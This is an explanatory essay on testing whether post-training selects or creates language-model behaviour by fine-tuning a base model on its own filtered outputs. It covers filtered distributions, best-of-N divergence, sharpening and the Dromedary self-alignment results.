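# Training a base model only on its own selected outputs, as a test of what post-training adds

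## The question and the procedure

Developers build the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code). The result is a *base model*, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. *Post-training* is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into something that answers questions and carries out requests.

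Researchers disagree about whether post-training only makes reliable what the base model could already do occasionally, or adds behaviour that was missing. One direct test is to have a base model write many answers, keep the good ones, train the same model only on those, and see how much the model then behaves like an assistant.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues whatever text it is given, so when that text is a question, it may not answer it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The base model GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, began "People went to the moon". Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI,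 said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Some webpages are lists of exercises, so GPT-3's continuation was a sensible prediction, even though it was useless as a reply.

GPT-3 might have explained the moon landing if given a different prompt, because a base model's output depends on the text it is continuing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if the input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this with a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

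Post-training removes the need for such a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe behind InstructGPT, which set the pattern for many later ones. The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (that is, trained it further on this smaller, chosen set of texts). The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate network, called the reward model, was trained to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning shifted the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. The recipe therefore used human-written answers at the start and human judgements of the model's own answers later, a difference that matters a great deal for the experiment.

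Assistant behaviour covers following instructions, being helpful, being honest and refusing harmful requests. The last three come from the criteria of Askell and colleagues: a helpful assistant clearly attempts the task and asks for details it needs; an honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and does not overstate its abilities; a harmless one politely refuses dangerous requests, such as helping to build a bomb. Skill at mathematics or programming is separate, although helpfulness depends on it. Much of the evidence comes from those fields because a program can check the answers.

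### Selection and creation

The *selection* claim holds that post-training raises the frequency of behaviours that the base model could already produce. The *creation* claim holds that it adds behaviours that the base model could not produce. Because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define what a model "could" produce as what it can produce within a realistic budget of samples and search. They call this its accessible support. They also warn that one cannot tell which of the two happened from a higher score after training or from the name of the training method, and that doing so requires knowing where the training text came from.

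OpenAI made an early version of the selection claim about InstructGPT. It suggested that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because post-training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so was unlikely to teach much that was new. That argument is weaker now because post-training has grown. According to Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, it now uses hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining.

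The best-known form of the claim is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, the strongest assistant of the time, in 43% of comparisons. The model was weaker at refusing harmful requests, which only 13 of its training examples covered. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10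 with malicious intent.

Marks and colleagues hold a related view about character. They think pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged that hypothesis by separating style from skill. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on growing sets of worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The same base model solved 46.5% of the test problems after training on 1,000 mathematics examples, but 14.7% after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples. Yet an AI judge preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. An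 experimenter who relies on such a judge can therefore easily mistake an assistant's style for skill.

Slow improvement counts against selection only if the hypothesis is read as saying that a few examples should bring out a capability in full. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that critics have read "capabilities" this way, and that the 2023 wording did not define its terms. A skill might be present in the base model and still take thousands of examples to make reliable.

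A result from Hassid and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that post-training selects abilities a model already has. They skipped pretraining and trained networks that started as random numbers on large sets of reasoning problems with solutions. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The pretrained versions did better by 8 to 20%. A network of random numbers has no mathematical ability to select, so post-training data on this scale can create ability. The experiment doesn't show whether it also does so when it starts from a capable base model.

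Recent work has moved towards asking the question separately for each model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) finds that two base models can already carry out several parts of the software repair routine, though their post-trained versions do so more consistently. One of the base models often edited and tested code but recovered poorly from errors, while the other tended to get stuck exploring. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities may depend on the state of the base model beforehand.

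### Training a model on its own selected text

Most of the support for selection is indirect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort it by what makes the adaptation look small: it needs few examples, changes few parameters, or needs no training because a prompt is enough. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* belongs with the prompting results, since it reports strong performance from examples placed in the prompt. In each case, researchers infer from the small size of the intervention that the assistant was already present in the base model.

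LIMA fine-tuned a model on 1,000 answers written by people, including 200 that the researchers wrote in a uniform helpful tone. With their prompts, the answers came to about 750,000 tokens, which is very little compared with a pretraining corpus. But this text still came from outside the model, and we can't tell from the final scores how much of the assistant's behavior came from it.

*Own-sample training* rules out that route by fine-tuning a base model only on its own outputs that pass a filter.

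1. Choose prompts. They should cover the behaviours of interest, including some harmful requests if refusal is among them, and a separate set stays back for testing.
2. Sample. The base model writes one or more answers to each prompt, usually inside a dialogue format so that it answers instead of adding further questions.
3. Filter. A program, a person, the model itself or another model decides which answers to keep. Everything else goes in the bin.
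4. Fine-tune. Starting from the same base model, training raises the probability of the kept answers, given the prompts.
5. Compare. The new model, the original base model and a fully post-trained model all take the same tests.

The experimenter may supply the prompts, the dialogue format, guiding principles or examples in the model's context while it samples, and the filter's decisions. Dromedary, an assistant from 2023, relied on a short list of written principles in this way. The training set may not include answers written by people or by a stronger model. A stronger model may serve as the filter, but the experimenter may use only its verdicts, not any text it writes.

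The boundary isn't always clear in practice. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) includes a procedure in which a model rewrites training answers from another source "in its own words" and then trains on the rewritten version. This falls outside own-sample training because the solutions come from elsewhere, even though the model writes every word. A workable rule is that outside text may include general instructions on how to answer, but not the answer to the prompt in question. The study also starts from a post-trained model, which would exclude it anyway. It reports gains that persist even when the original model gets a very large number of attempts at each problem, and attributes them to new capability. That may well be right, but the gains aren't evidence about what a model's unaided samples contain.

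The filter's decisions are also outside information, though each one carries very little. Picking one answer out of sixteen conveys at most four bits, so 10,000 prompts add at most 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes. That amount is not negligible, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues find that some whole adaptations take only a few kilobytes. But the filter cannot write sentences, so if the base model never produces an acceptable refusal, the filter has none to keep.

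The test is constructive in the mathematical sense, in which a proof shows that an object exists by producing it. Own-sample training builds an assistant from the base model's own text, while the indirect arguments only give reasons to infer that one was already there. The trained model also works without the guiding prompt, so its behavior comes from a change to the model rather than from a long preamble.

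### What a success might support

If the new model comes close to the fully post-trained one, the experiment directly shows that, with these prompts and this filter, training on text the base model could write was enough to produce the behaviours tested.

Successfully training a base model on its own selected outputs would not show that ordinary post-training worked the same way. Ouyang and colleagues began with answers that contractors had written, and Hassid and colleagues note that the supervised part of current pipelines often uses the outputs of other models. A model trained like that could have learned its refusals by imitation, even if an experimenter could have found good refusals among the base model's samples.

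If the training succeeds, how much credit pretraining deserves depends on how many samples the filter discarded for each one it kept. Suppose a program printed random letters and a filter kept only the good answers. Given enough time, the kept texts would make a fine training set, but all the credit would belong to the filter. A real base model is very different from that program, but the difference is one of degree. Success with three samples per prompt is therefore much stronger evidence of pretraining's contribution than success with a million.

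### Recovered share

"Close to the fully post-trained model" calls for a number. The *recovered share* is the part of the improvement from full post-training that own-sample training achieves:

recovered share = (own-sample score − base score) ÷ (fully post-trained score − base score)

On a hypothetical test, the base model might score 40, the own-sample model 55 and the fully post-trained model 60. Own-sample training would then give 15 of the 20 points gained by full post-training, so the recovered share would be 75%.

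All three models must come from the same base model. Suppose the experimenter compared the results with somebody else's assistant, built on a better base model, that scores 70. The share would drop to 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, although the own-sample training had not changed. The extra ten points would come from the better base model, but the experimenter would wrongly count them as gains that selection had failed to recover.

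The result also depends on the test conditions. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* ran its base models and its post-trained models under different protocols, and it cautions that the comparison is therefore only descriptive. The prompt can also change the figures. Ouyang and colleagues report that judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. In the invented test, if a better prompt raised the base model's score from 40 to 50, the recovered share would fall from 75% to 50%. An experimenter should therefore say which prompt the base model had. If the gap between the base model and the full assistant is small, a point or two of noise can change the share greatly, even pushing it past 100%.

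Finally, the share may differ from one behaviour to the next. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measures a related quantity by adding only the superficial part of alignment to a base model and comparing the result with the fully aligned model. That part accounted for much of the alignment, especially in safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of it. An average over refusals and mathematics problems could easily be far from the share for either.

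## What selection does to a model's probabilities

Sampling and filtering in own-sample training have an exact mathematical description, so an experimenter can calculate how far a filter shifts a model's probabilities.

### The filtered distribution

For a prompt x, a base model gives every possible answer y some probability, written p(y|x). Suppose an experimenter draws answers until one passes the filter, and keeps that one. The kept answer then follows the *filtered distribution*:

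q(y|x) = p(y|x) · 1[y accepted] ÷ Z(x)

The term 1[y accepted] equals 1 if the filter accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. Z(x) is the acceptance rate, the total probability the base model gives to answers the filter accepts. Rejected answers drop to zero probability, and each accepted answer becomes 1/Z(x) times as probable as before. The proportions among accepted answers stay the same. If the base model refuses curtly twice as often as it refuses politely, and the filter accepts both, curt refusals remain twice as common.

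The usual measure of distance between two such distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. Here every accepted answer becomes 1/Z times more probable, so the divergence from the base model is log(1/Z). If a filter accepts one answer in 64, the divergence is 6 bits per prompt, using base-2 logarithms.

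*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that q is the closest distribution to the base model p among all those that give only accepted answers. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the one-line proof. For any distribution π that gives only accepted answers, the divergence of π from p equals the divergence of π from q plus log(1/Z), where Z is the probability that the filter accepts an answer from the base model. A divergence is never negative, so the total is smallest when π equals q. An assistant that always passed the one-in-64 filter would therefore diverge from the base model by at least 6 bits, however its developers trained it.

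The acceptance rate also determines how many samples the experimenter needs. If each draw passes with probability Z, the chance that N draws include at least one acceptable answer is 1 − (1 − Z)^N.

| Acceptance rate | Divergence per prompt | Chance that 64 draws include an acceptable answer | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | almost 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 64 | 6 bits | 64% | about 190 |
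| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 0.006% | about 3 million |

As the acceptance rate falls, the divergence grows slowly, but the number of samples needed grows much faster. Drawing a fixed number of samples per prompt also leaves a training set of mostly easy prompts. With 64 draws each, nearly every prompt with an acceptance rate of one in ten yields a training example, but about 94% of those with a rate of one in 1,000 yield none and drop out.

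### Best-of-N and reward training

Many filters produce a score instead of a verdict. The experimenter can then draw N answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a procedure called *best-of-N*. Its divergence from the base model is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. For N = 64 this comes to 3.17, or about 4.6 bits.

The formula can be derived from ranks. Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score below it. The base model's ranks are spread evenly, so their density is 1 everywhere. The highest of N ranks has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The logarithm of that density, averaged over the selected answers, is log N − (N − 1)/N. The first term comes from the factor N and the second from u^(N−1).

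Several papers had treated this expression as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The good output's probability can at most double, however large N becomes, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the expression grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when repeated outputs are unlikely. If no single answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance, the error at N = 64 is at most about 0.01 bits. Long answers with finely graded scores should usually meet that condition, but one-word answers do not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that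 processing data cannot add information to it.

Best-of-64 diverges from the base model by at most 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for a one-in-64 filter, because it doesn't always satisfy the filter. In 36% of cases none of the 64 draws is acceptable, and the procedure keeps a bad answer anyway. If the score is pass or fail, the actual divergence here is about 2.9 bits. The experimenter can avoid the bad answers by discarding prompts on which nothing passed. The remaining answers then follow q exactly, but on an easier mix of prompts.

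Reinforcement learning has a closely related target. Developers often train a model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, β times the divergence from the model they started with. The distribution that does best is an *exponential tilt* of the original:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) ÷ (a normalising constant)

R(x,y) is the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, every accepted answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so their relative proportions again stay the same. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution converges to the filtered one as β shrinks towards zero. A good prompt can act as a softer filter, making some answers more likely without excluding others.

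Li and Liu use the tilt to explain why training can seem to produce an ability suddenly. Suppose a careful answer gets a reward of 1, a careless one gets 0, and the base model writes the careless one 1,000 times as often. With β = 0.2, the tilt multiplies the careful answer's relative frequency by about 148, so the careless answer is still about seven times as common. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, which makes the careful answer 22 times as common as the careless one. A test that takes one answer per question would show a large jump between the two settings, although both only reweight answers the base model already writes.

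### Why "could" needs a budget

The filtered distribution exists whenever Z is above zero, which is practically always the case because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Wu and colleagues trace this to softmax, the network's last step, which gives every token a positive probability. "The base model could already produce it" is therefore true of a perfect refusal, a correct proof of a famous conjecture (if one exists) and a page of gibberish. Since it is equally true of an untrained network with random weights, it is no evidence about pretraining.

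The probability of one particular text is not very informative, because any specific 200-word reply is extremely improbable, including replies that a model gives all the time in slightly different words. The useful quantities are the total probability of all acceptable replies and the number of draws it takes to get one.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how far the answer depends on the number of draws. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tried it on a set of puzzles called dice. With up to four attempts per puzzle it solved none. It solved 6% with 16 attempts, 36% with 256, 54% with 2,048 and all of them with 8,192. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 18% at the first attempt and all of them within 32. Whether the original model "could" solve these puzzles has no answer until somebody names a number of attempts. (It was not a base model in the strict sense,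 since it had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Some successes in 8,192 attempts may also be lucky guesses.)

When a model's samples contain no success, how much this tells us about its success rate depends on the number of samples. If 8,192 independent samples contain no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

Li and Liu include the budget in their definition of accessible support, and they divide behaviours into four regimes. In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behaviour stably under ordinary sampling, as with many matters of format and style, and post-training only has to make it consistent. In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare in a single attempt but appears among many, so a filter can find it and training can make it common. Both count as selection. In *barrier-crossing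 discovery*, the behaviour depends on a long run of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling cannot reliably sustain. Reaching it requires changing how the model generates its attempts, for instance by adding search, checks on partial answers, or tools. In the *unsupported* regime, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability, so reweighting cannot produce it. This is a limiting case, because softmax gives every output some probability.

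Own-sample training with ordinary sampling can succeed only where the behaviour is stable or in the reachable tail. But whether a behaviour is in the tail or behind a barrier can depend on whether the filter checks whole outputs or individual steps. For example, if the base model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, whole proofs succeed about once in a million attempts. If a checker inspects every step and the model retries only the step that failed, a correct proof takes about 40 single-step draws. The model, the words and the finished proof are the same in both cases. The checker also supplies the same amount of information, because 20 choices at 1 bit each and one choice at odds of a million to one both come to about 20 bits. Yet an experimenter with a budget of 1,000 draws would class the proof as out of reach when checking whole proofs and within reach when checking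 each step.

Li and Liu acknowledge this looseness, describing accessible support as a diagnostic concept rather than a formal object "with a unique estimator". Its boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the test and the computing budget, so two laboratories could classify the same result differently without either making a mistake. It makes sense to report the conditions along with the verdict, for example "acceptable answers on 90% of prompts within 64 draws".

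### Sharpening

When the model judges its own answers, the filter has no outside information. By the data-processing inequality, training on the answers it selects cannot add new information to the model, which leaves open the question of how this training could help.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model may contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to use. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A model can quickly compute the probability of a finished answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable complete answer is computationally intractable in the worst case.

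A model that chooses the most likely word at every step can miss its most likely complete answer. Suppose it begins with the word A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a 90% chance, which gives that complete answer a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at every step leads to A and a 6% answer, while drawing several complete answers and comparing their probabilities soon finds the 36% one.

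Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for training that shifts a model towards the answers that it rates highest itself. In the version closest to own-sample training, the model writes N answers to each prompt, and the experimenter keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, then fine-tunes the model on the kept answers. This adds no information, but the trained model can give in one attempt an answer that used to take many.

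Training a model on its own most probable answers only helps if those answers are also good. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 samples per prompt. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on its most probable answers raised its accuracy by 19% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 12% on a logic test and 2% on school mathematics, compared with the original model choosing the most likely token at each step. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained about 9% on the competition problems, with an uncertainty of more than 5 points. These figures slightly overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint during training. In related tests without training, drawing more samples sometimes reduced accuracy, in one case because the most probable answers were short and skipped the reasoning. All the models had already been through post-training, so the experiment supports the mechanism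 but doesn't show how much of the gain from post-training a base model could recover this way.

The theory also says how good the starting model has to be. Write y*(x) for the answer to prompt x that the base model considers most probable. The *coverage coefficient* is

C = the average over prompts of 1 ÷ p(y*(x)|x)

The answer takes 1/p draws to appear on average, so C is the average waiting time. Huang and colleagues count a model as sharpened if it gives the top answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts. Filtered fine-tuning achieves this if the number of samples per prompt is at least on the order of (C/ε) · log(2/δ), there are enough prompts, and the network can represent the best-of-N distribution. The coverage condition therefore requires C/ε to be within the sampling budget.

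They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a total number of samples at least proportional to C, apart from a logarithmic factor. Filtered fine-tuning matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and its dependence on δ, so in that sense it is optimal when coverage is sufficient.

With an outside filter, the natural counterpart of C is the average of 1/Z, the expected number of draws needed to get one accepted answer. This average can be very large even when the average acceptance rate is high. Suppose that 99 of 100 prompts have an acceptance rate of one half and the other has a rate of one in a million. The average acceptance rate is 49.5%, but the average number of draws needed is about 10,000, nearly all of it due to the one prompt. If that prompt is a dangerous request and the rare accepted answer is a refusal,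 the experimenter can't simply drop the prompt.

However, Huang and colleagues prove that a reinforcement learning method with an exploration bonus can work without coverage. The method samples answers from the model as it changes during training, and uses what it learns from some answers to predict the value of others. The number of samples it needs depends on how well what it learns from some answers applies to others, not on how often the base model wrote the best answer. For a simple class of models with d adjustable features, the number of samples needed for exploration grows as a power of d, while filtered fine-tuning can need exponentially many.

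The result comes with extra assumptions. The top answer must beat every rival by a fixed factor, the probabilities must not be too extreme, the method must be able to query the probability of any answer, and the class of models must have the right structure. Huang and colleagues call their main example stylised, and a large language model can't be assumed to meet these conditions. But the theorem does show that a base model can have the relevant information even when own-sample training fails because acceptable answers are too rare. A better search method might have extracted it, and the simplest attempt at one is to sample again from each newly trained model.

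### How much information the filter supplies

An outside filter that picks one of 64 answers adds at most 6 bits of information per prompt, or 7.5 kilobytes over 10,000 prompts. Anyone with the base model, the prompts and the same random seed could regenerate all 640,000 samples and rebuild the training set from a 7.5-kilobyte list of the chosen ones.

Human-written answers carry far more information than a choice among a model's outputs. The LIMA answers averaged about 750 tokens. If each token took two bits after compression, which is only an illustrative figure, one answer would hold 1,500 bits, or 250 times the six bits in a choice among 64 outputs.

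The count covers only the filter's choices, though. At even 100 bits each, the 10,000 prompts would add another 125 kilobytes.

Whether 7.5 kilobytes is a lot depends on how much information it takes to adapt a base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured this to make the superficial alignment hypothesis precise. They define the *complexity* of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a pretrained model's weights without counting them toward its length, that length measures how much information still has to be added. They interpret the hypothesis as saying that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one with the pretrained model.

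Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained either compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, a small set of extra weights, or a compressed prompt. They counted the script and all its data towards a program's length, but not standard software libraries. For each length, they recorded the best score that any program reached.

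Some of the programs were tiny. The three base models they used, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model (Olmo3 32B) to 72.2%, and 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise instructions took larger programs, and the best scores required a little over 1.25 megabytes.

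By that standard, 7.5 kilobytes is substantial, almost 14 times the size of the program that took the largest model to 72.2%. A filter's choices are probably less efficient than that program, because many of them will teach the model the same thing, but the small total isn't enough to conclude that the filter contributed little.

The best performance often required a much longer program. The 3-billion-parameter base model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes before its mathematics score levelled off. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible to reach and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. This fits the selection view well.

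One of their results fits it less well. Their best mathematics score from SmolLM3 was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it, and no program they tried, of any length, closed that gap. This could mean that post-training created new ability, but they might have missed a better program. The post-training data also included training material for the same mathematics and instruction tests.

A behaviour can also need almost no added information and still lie far outside the accessible support, beyond the reach of a realistic budget of samples. This is because the definition of complexity puts no limit on running time. A few lines of code that try every possible proof until a checker accepts one would count as a very short program for proving theorems, even if it ran for longer than the age of the universe. An argument for selection therefore has to address both the added information and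 the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is much easier to measure.

### The trained model is not the filtered distribution

Everything so far describes the kept samples, but the trained model is a neural network fitted to a limited number of them. With a flexible enough network and unlimited samples, fine-tuning would reproduce q. Real fine-tuning only approximates q, and the errors depend on the training method.

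Kruszewski and colleagues show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the divergence of q from the trained model. This divergence is large if the model gives very little probability to any of the accepted answers, but rises only slightly if it sometimes gives rejected ones. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, of the trained model from its target, which heavily penalises rejected answers but lets the model stop producing many of the accepted ones. Own-sample fine-tuning should therefore preserve more variety than reinforcement learning, but also produce more mistakes.

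Kruszewski and colleagues tested the trade-off with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs for a program to check. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, made the model's first attempt much more reliable, but by 16 attempts per problem the original model was solving more problems. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. A method closer to the fine-tuning end of the range improved the first attempt by less but solved the most problems with 256 attempts at each. The study covers only one model and one kind of task.

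Wu and colleagues found similar losses on a larger scale. They prove that an exact tilt towards correct answers can never lower the chance of success, for any number of attempts. Yet one reinforcement-trained model they examined failed on 175 questions that the original had solved with the same number of attempts, and solved only 48 that the original had not. When successes are rare, chance alone will produce some differences in both directions, but it is hard to explain an imbalance of more than three to one that way. The imbalance suggests that training did something an exact tilt does not describe.

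The difference matters most on prompts that were not used in training. In the formula, each prompt has its own filtered distribution, which depends on which answers to that prompt the filter accepts. The filter has not been applied to answers to a new prompt, so the network extends the patterns it learned from its training answers, including features the filter never checked. An assistant depends on this generalisation to be useful.

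Training a base model on its own selected outputs may also improve its answers to prompts it wasn't trained on, which complicates the case for selection. Suppose the base model gives an acceptable answer to a hard test prompt once in a million draws, and once in ten after fine-tuning on its own answers to easier prompts. The base model could easily produce all the training text, but getting an acceptable answer to the hard prompt would have taken more draws than any realistic sampling budget allows, so the improvement there is creation by Li and Liu's definition. To detect this, the experimenter has to sample the base model on the test prompts too and record how many draws it takes to get an acceptable answer to each.

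## Drawing assistant-like answers from a base model

A base model rarely answers as an assistant would, even when the prompt clearly calls for an answer. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model 434 short questions on disputed topics, formatted with little more than the headings "Query" and "Answer". Its answers averaged 37 words, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 2.21 out of 5. Answers from Llama 2 Chat, the post-trained version of the same model, averaged 412 words and scored 4.78.

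The headings make an answer likely, but the word "Answer" could introduce a quiz key, a forum reply or an encyclopedia entry, so the samples vary. Lake and colleagues print one sample that is a block of JSON, a format for computer data. An experimenter could draw hundreds of samples and keep the few good ones, but changing the prompt usually takes much less work.

### The prompt as a soft filter

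Suppose the experimenter puts some guiding text c before the question, such as a list of principles or a few worked examples. Bayes' rule gives the effect on each answer:

p(y|x,c) = p(y|x) · p(c|x,y) ÷ p(c|x)

Here p(c|x,y) is the probability that a document containing question x and answer y also began with the guiding text c, and p(c|x) is the average of that probability over all the answers the base model might give. An answer therefore becomes more likely if it fits c better than the average answer does. The filtered distribution has the same formula, except that p(c|x,y) can only be 1 or 0 and p(c|x) is the acceptance rate Z, so a prompt acts as a soft version of the filter.

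For example, suppose a base model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time, and the guiding prompt is 200 times as likely to come before a refusal as before a compliant answer. The prompt raises the odds of a refusal from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. This cuts the average number of draws needed to get a refusal from 100 to about 1.5. But if the base model refused only once in a million draws, the same prompt would raise the rate to only about one in 5,000.

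If the experimenter also applies a hard filter to the prompted samples, the effects of the prompt and the filter multiply. The kept answers no longer appear in the same proportions as in the base model, because a polite prompt, for example, favours polite refusals over curt ones.

The identity is exact only if p(y|x) averages over all the text that might come before the question. A model may behave somewhat differently when the question is at the start of a document.

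The identity holds even when the guiding text c contains the answer, so it doesn't show that prompted text is always the base model's own. If c is an instruction to repeat a given paragraph, the model will almost certainly produce that paragraph, even if it would never have written it otherwise. The selection claim therefore depends on how much c reveals about each answer.

### How Sun and colleagues built Dromedary

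A prompt has to be present every time the model answers. *Context distillation* removes that need. The model first answers with the prompt in place, and the experimenter then trains it to give the same answers without the prompt. Askell and colleagues introduced the technique in the 2021 paper that used the long prompt of invented conversations.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues used this approach to build a whole assistant, Dromedary, from the base model LLaMA-65B in four stages.

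1. **Instructions.** The base model wrote its own training prompts by *Self-Instruct*, a method that starts from 175 handwritten tasks, has the model invent more, removes poor or repetitive ones and repeats. This gave 267,597 prompts. The team also listed 20 types of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or may get wrong, such as those needing real-time information or legal expertise. The base model proposed topics for each type and then wrote 99,121 more prompts.
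2. **Answers.** The base model answered these prompts after reading 16 principles and five worked examples. One principle tells it to discourage illegal, immoral or harmful topics, and another to admit when it doesn't know something. Each example includes "internal thoughts" that name the principles that apply. In one, the user asks who is president of the US in 2025. The thoughts note that the assistant's knowledge ends in 2021, and the reply declines to predict.
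3. **Fine-tuning.** The team fine-tuned the original base model on the prompts and answers, without the principles, the examples or the thoughts. A short introduction stayed in place, describing Dromedary as a helpful, ethical and reliable assistant.
4. **Longer answers.** The stage-three model was often too brief, and sometimes recited Wikipedia instead of answering. The team prompted it to write at length, collected 358,777 answers and fine-tuned the original base model on those.

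The answers may be short partly because of the method. The principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens, so Sun and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens. They later trained Dromedary-2 from LLaMA-2, which has a context window of about 4,000 tokens. With better examples, Dromedary-2 improved on the original even without the fourth stage.

According to the appendix, the team also removed low-quality responses between the second and third stages, leaving 258,878 pairs from 366,718 prompts, or about 71%. If the acceptance rate was similar across prompts, this filter shifted the distribution by only about half a bit per prompt. Most of the selection probably came from the principles and examples.

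The third-stage model's training nearly fits the definition of own-sample training used here, except that the data also included 910 modified question-and-answer pairs from another project, Vicuna, to teach the model to identify itself. These pairs made up less than 0.4% of the data, but they are directly relevant to the assistant's identity. The final model's training fits the definition less closely because it used an intermediate model's answers, so the final model is the product of two rounds.

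### How Dromedary scored

Sun and colleagues tested the models on HHH Eval, a set of roughly 200 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each comparison gives the model two candidate answers, and the score is how often it prefers the better one. Alpaca-65B, in the table below, is LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples with answers from Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI assistant.

| | LLaMA-65B | Alpaca-65B | Dromedary, third stage | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
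|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
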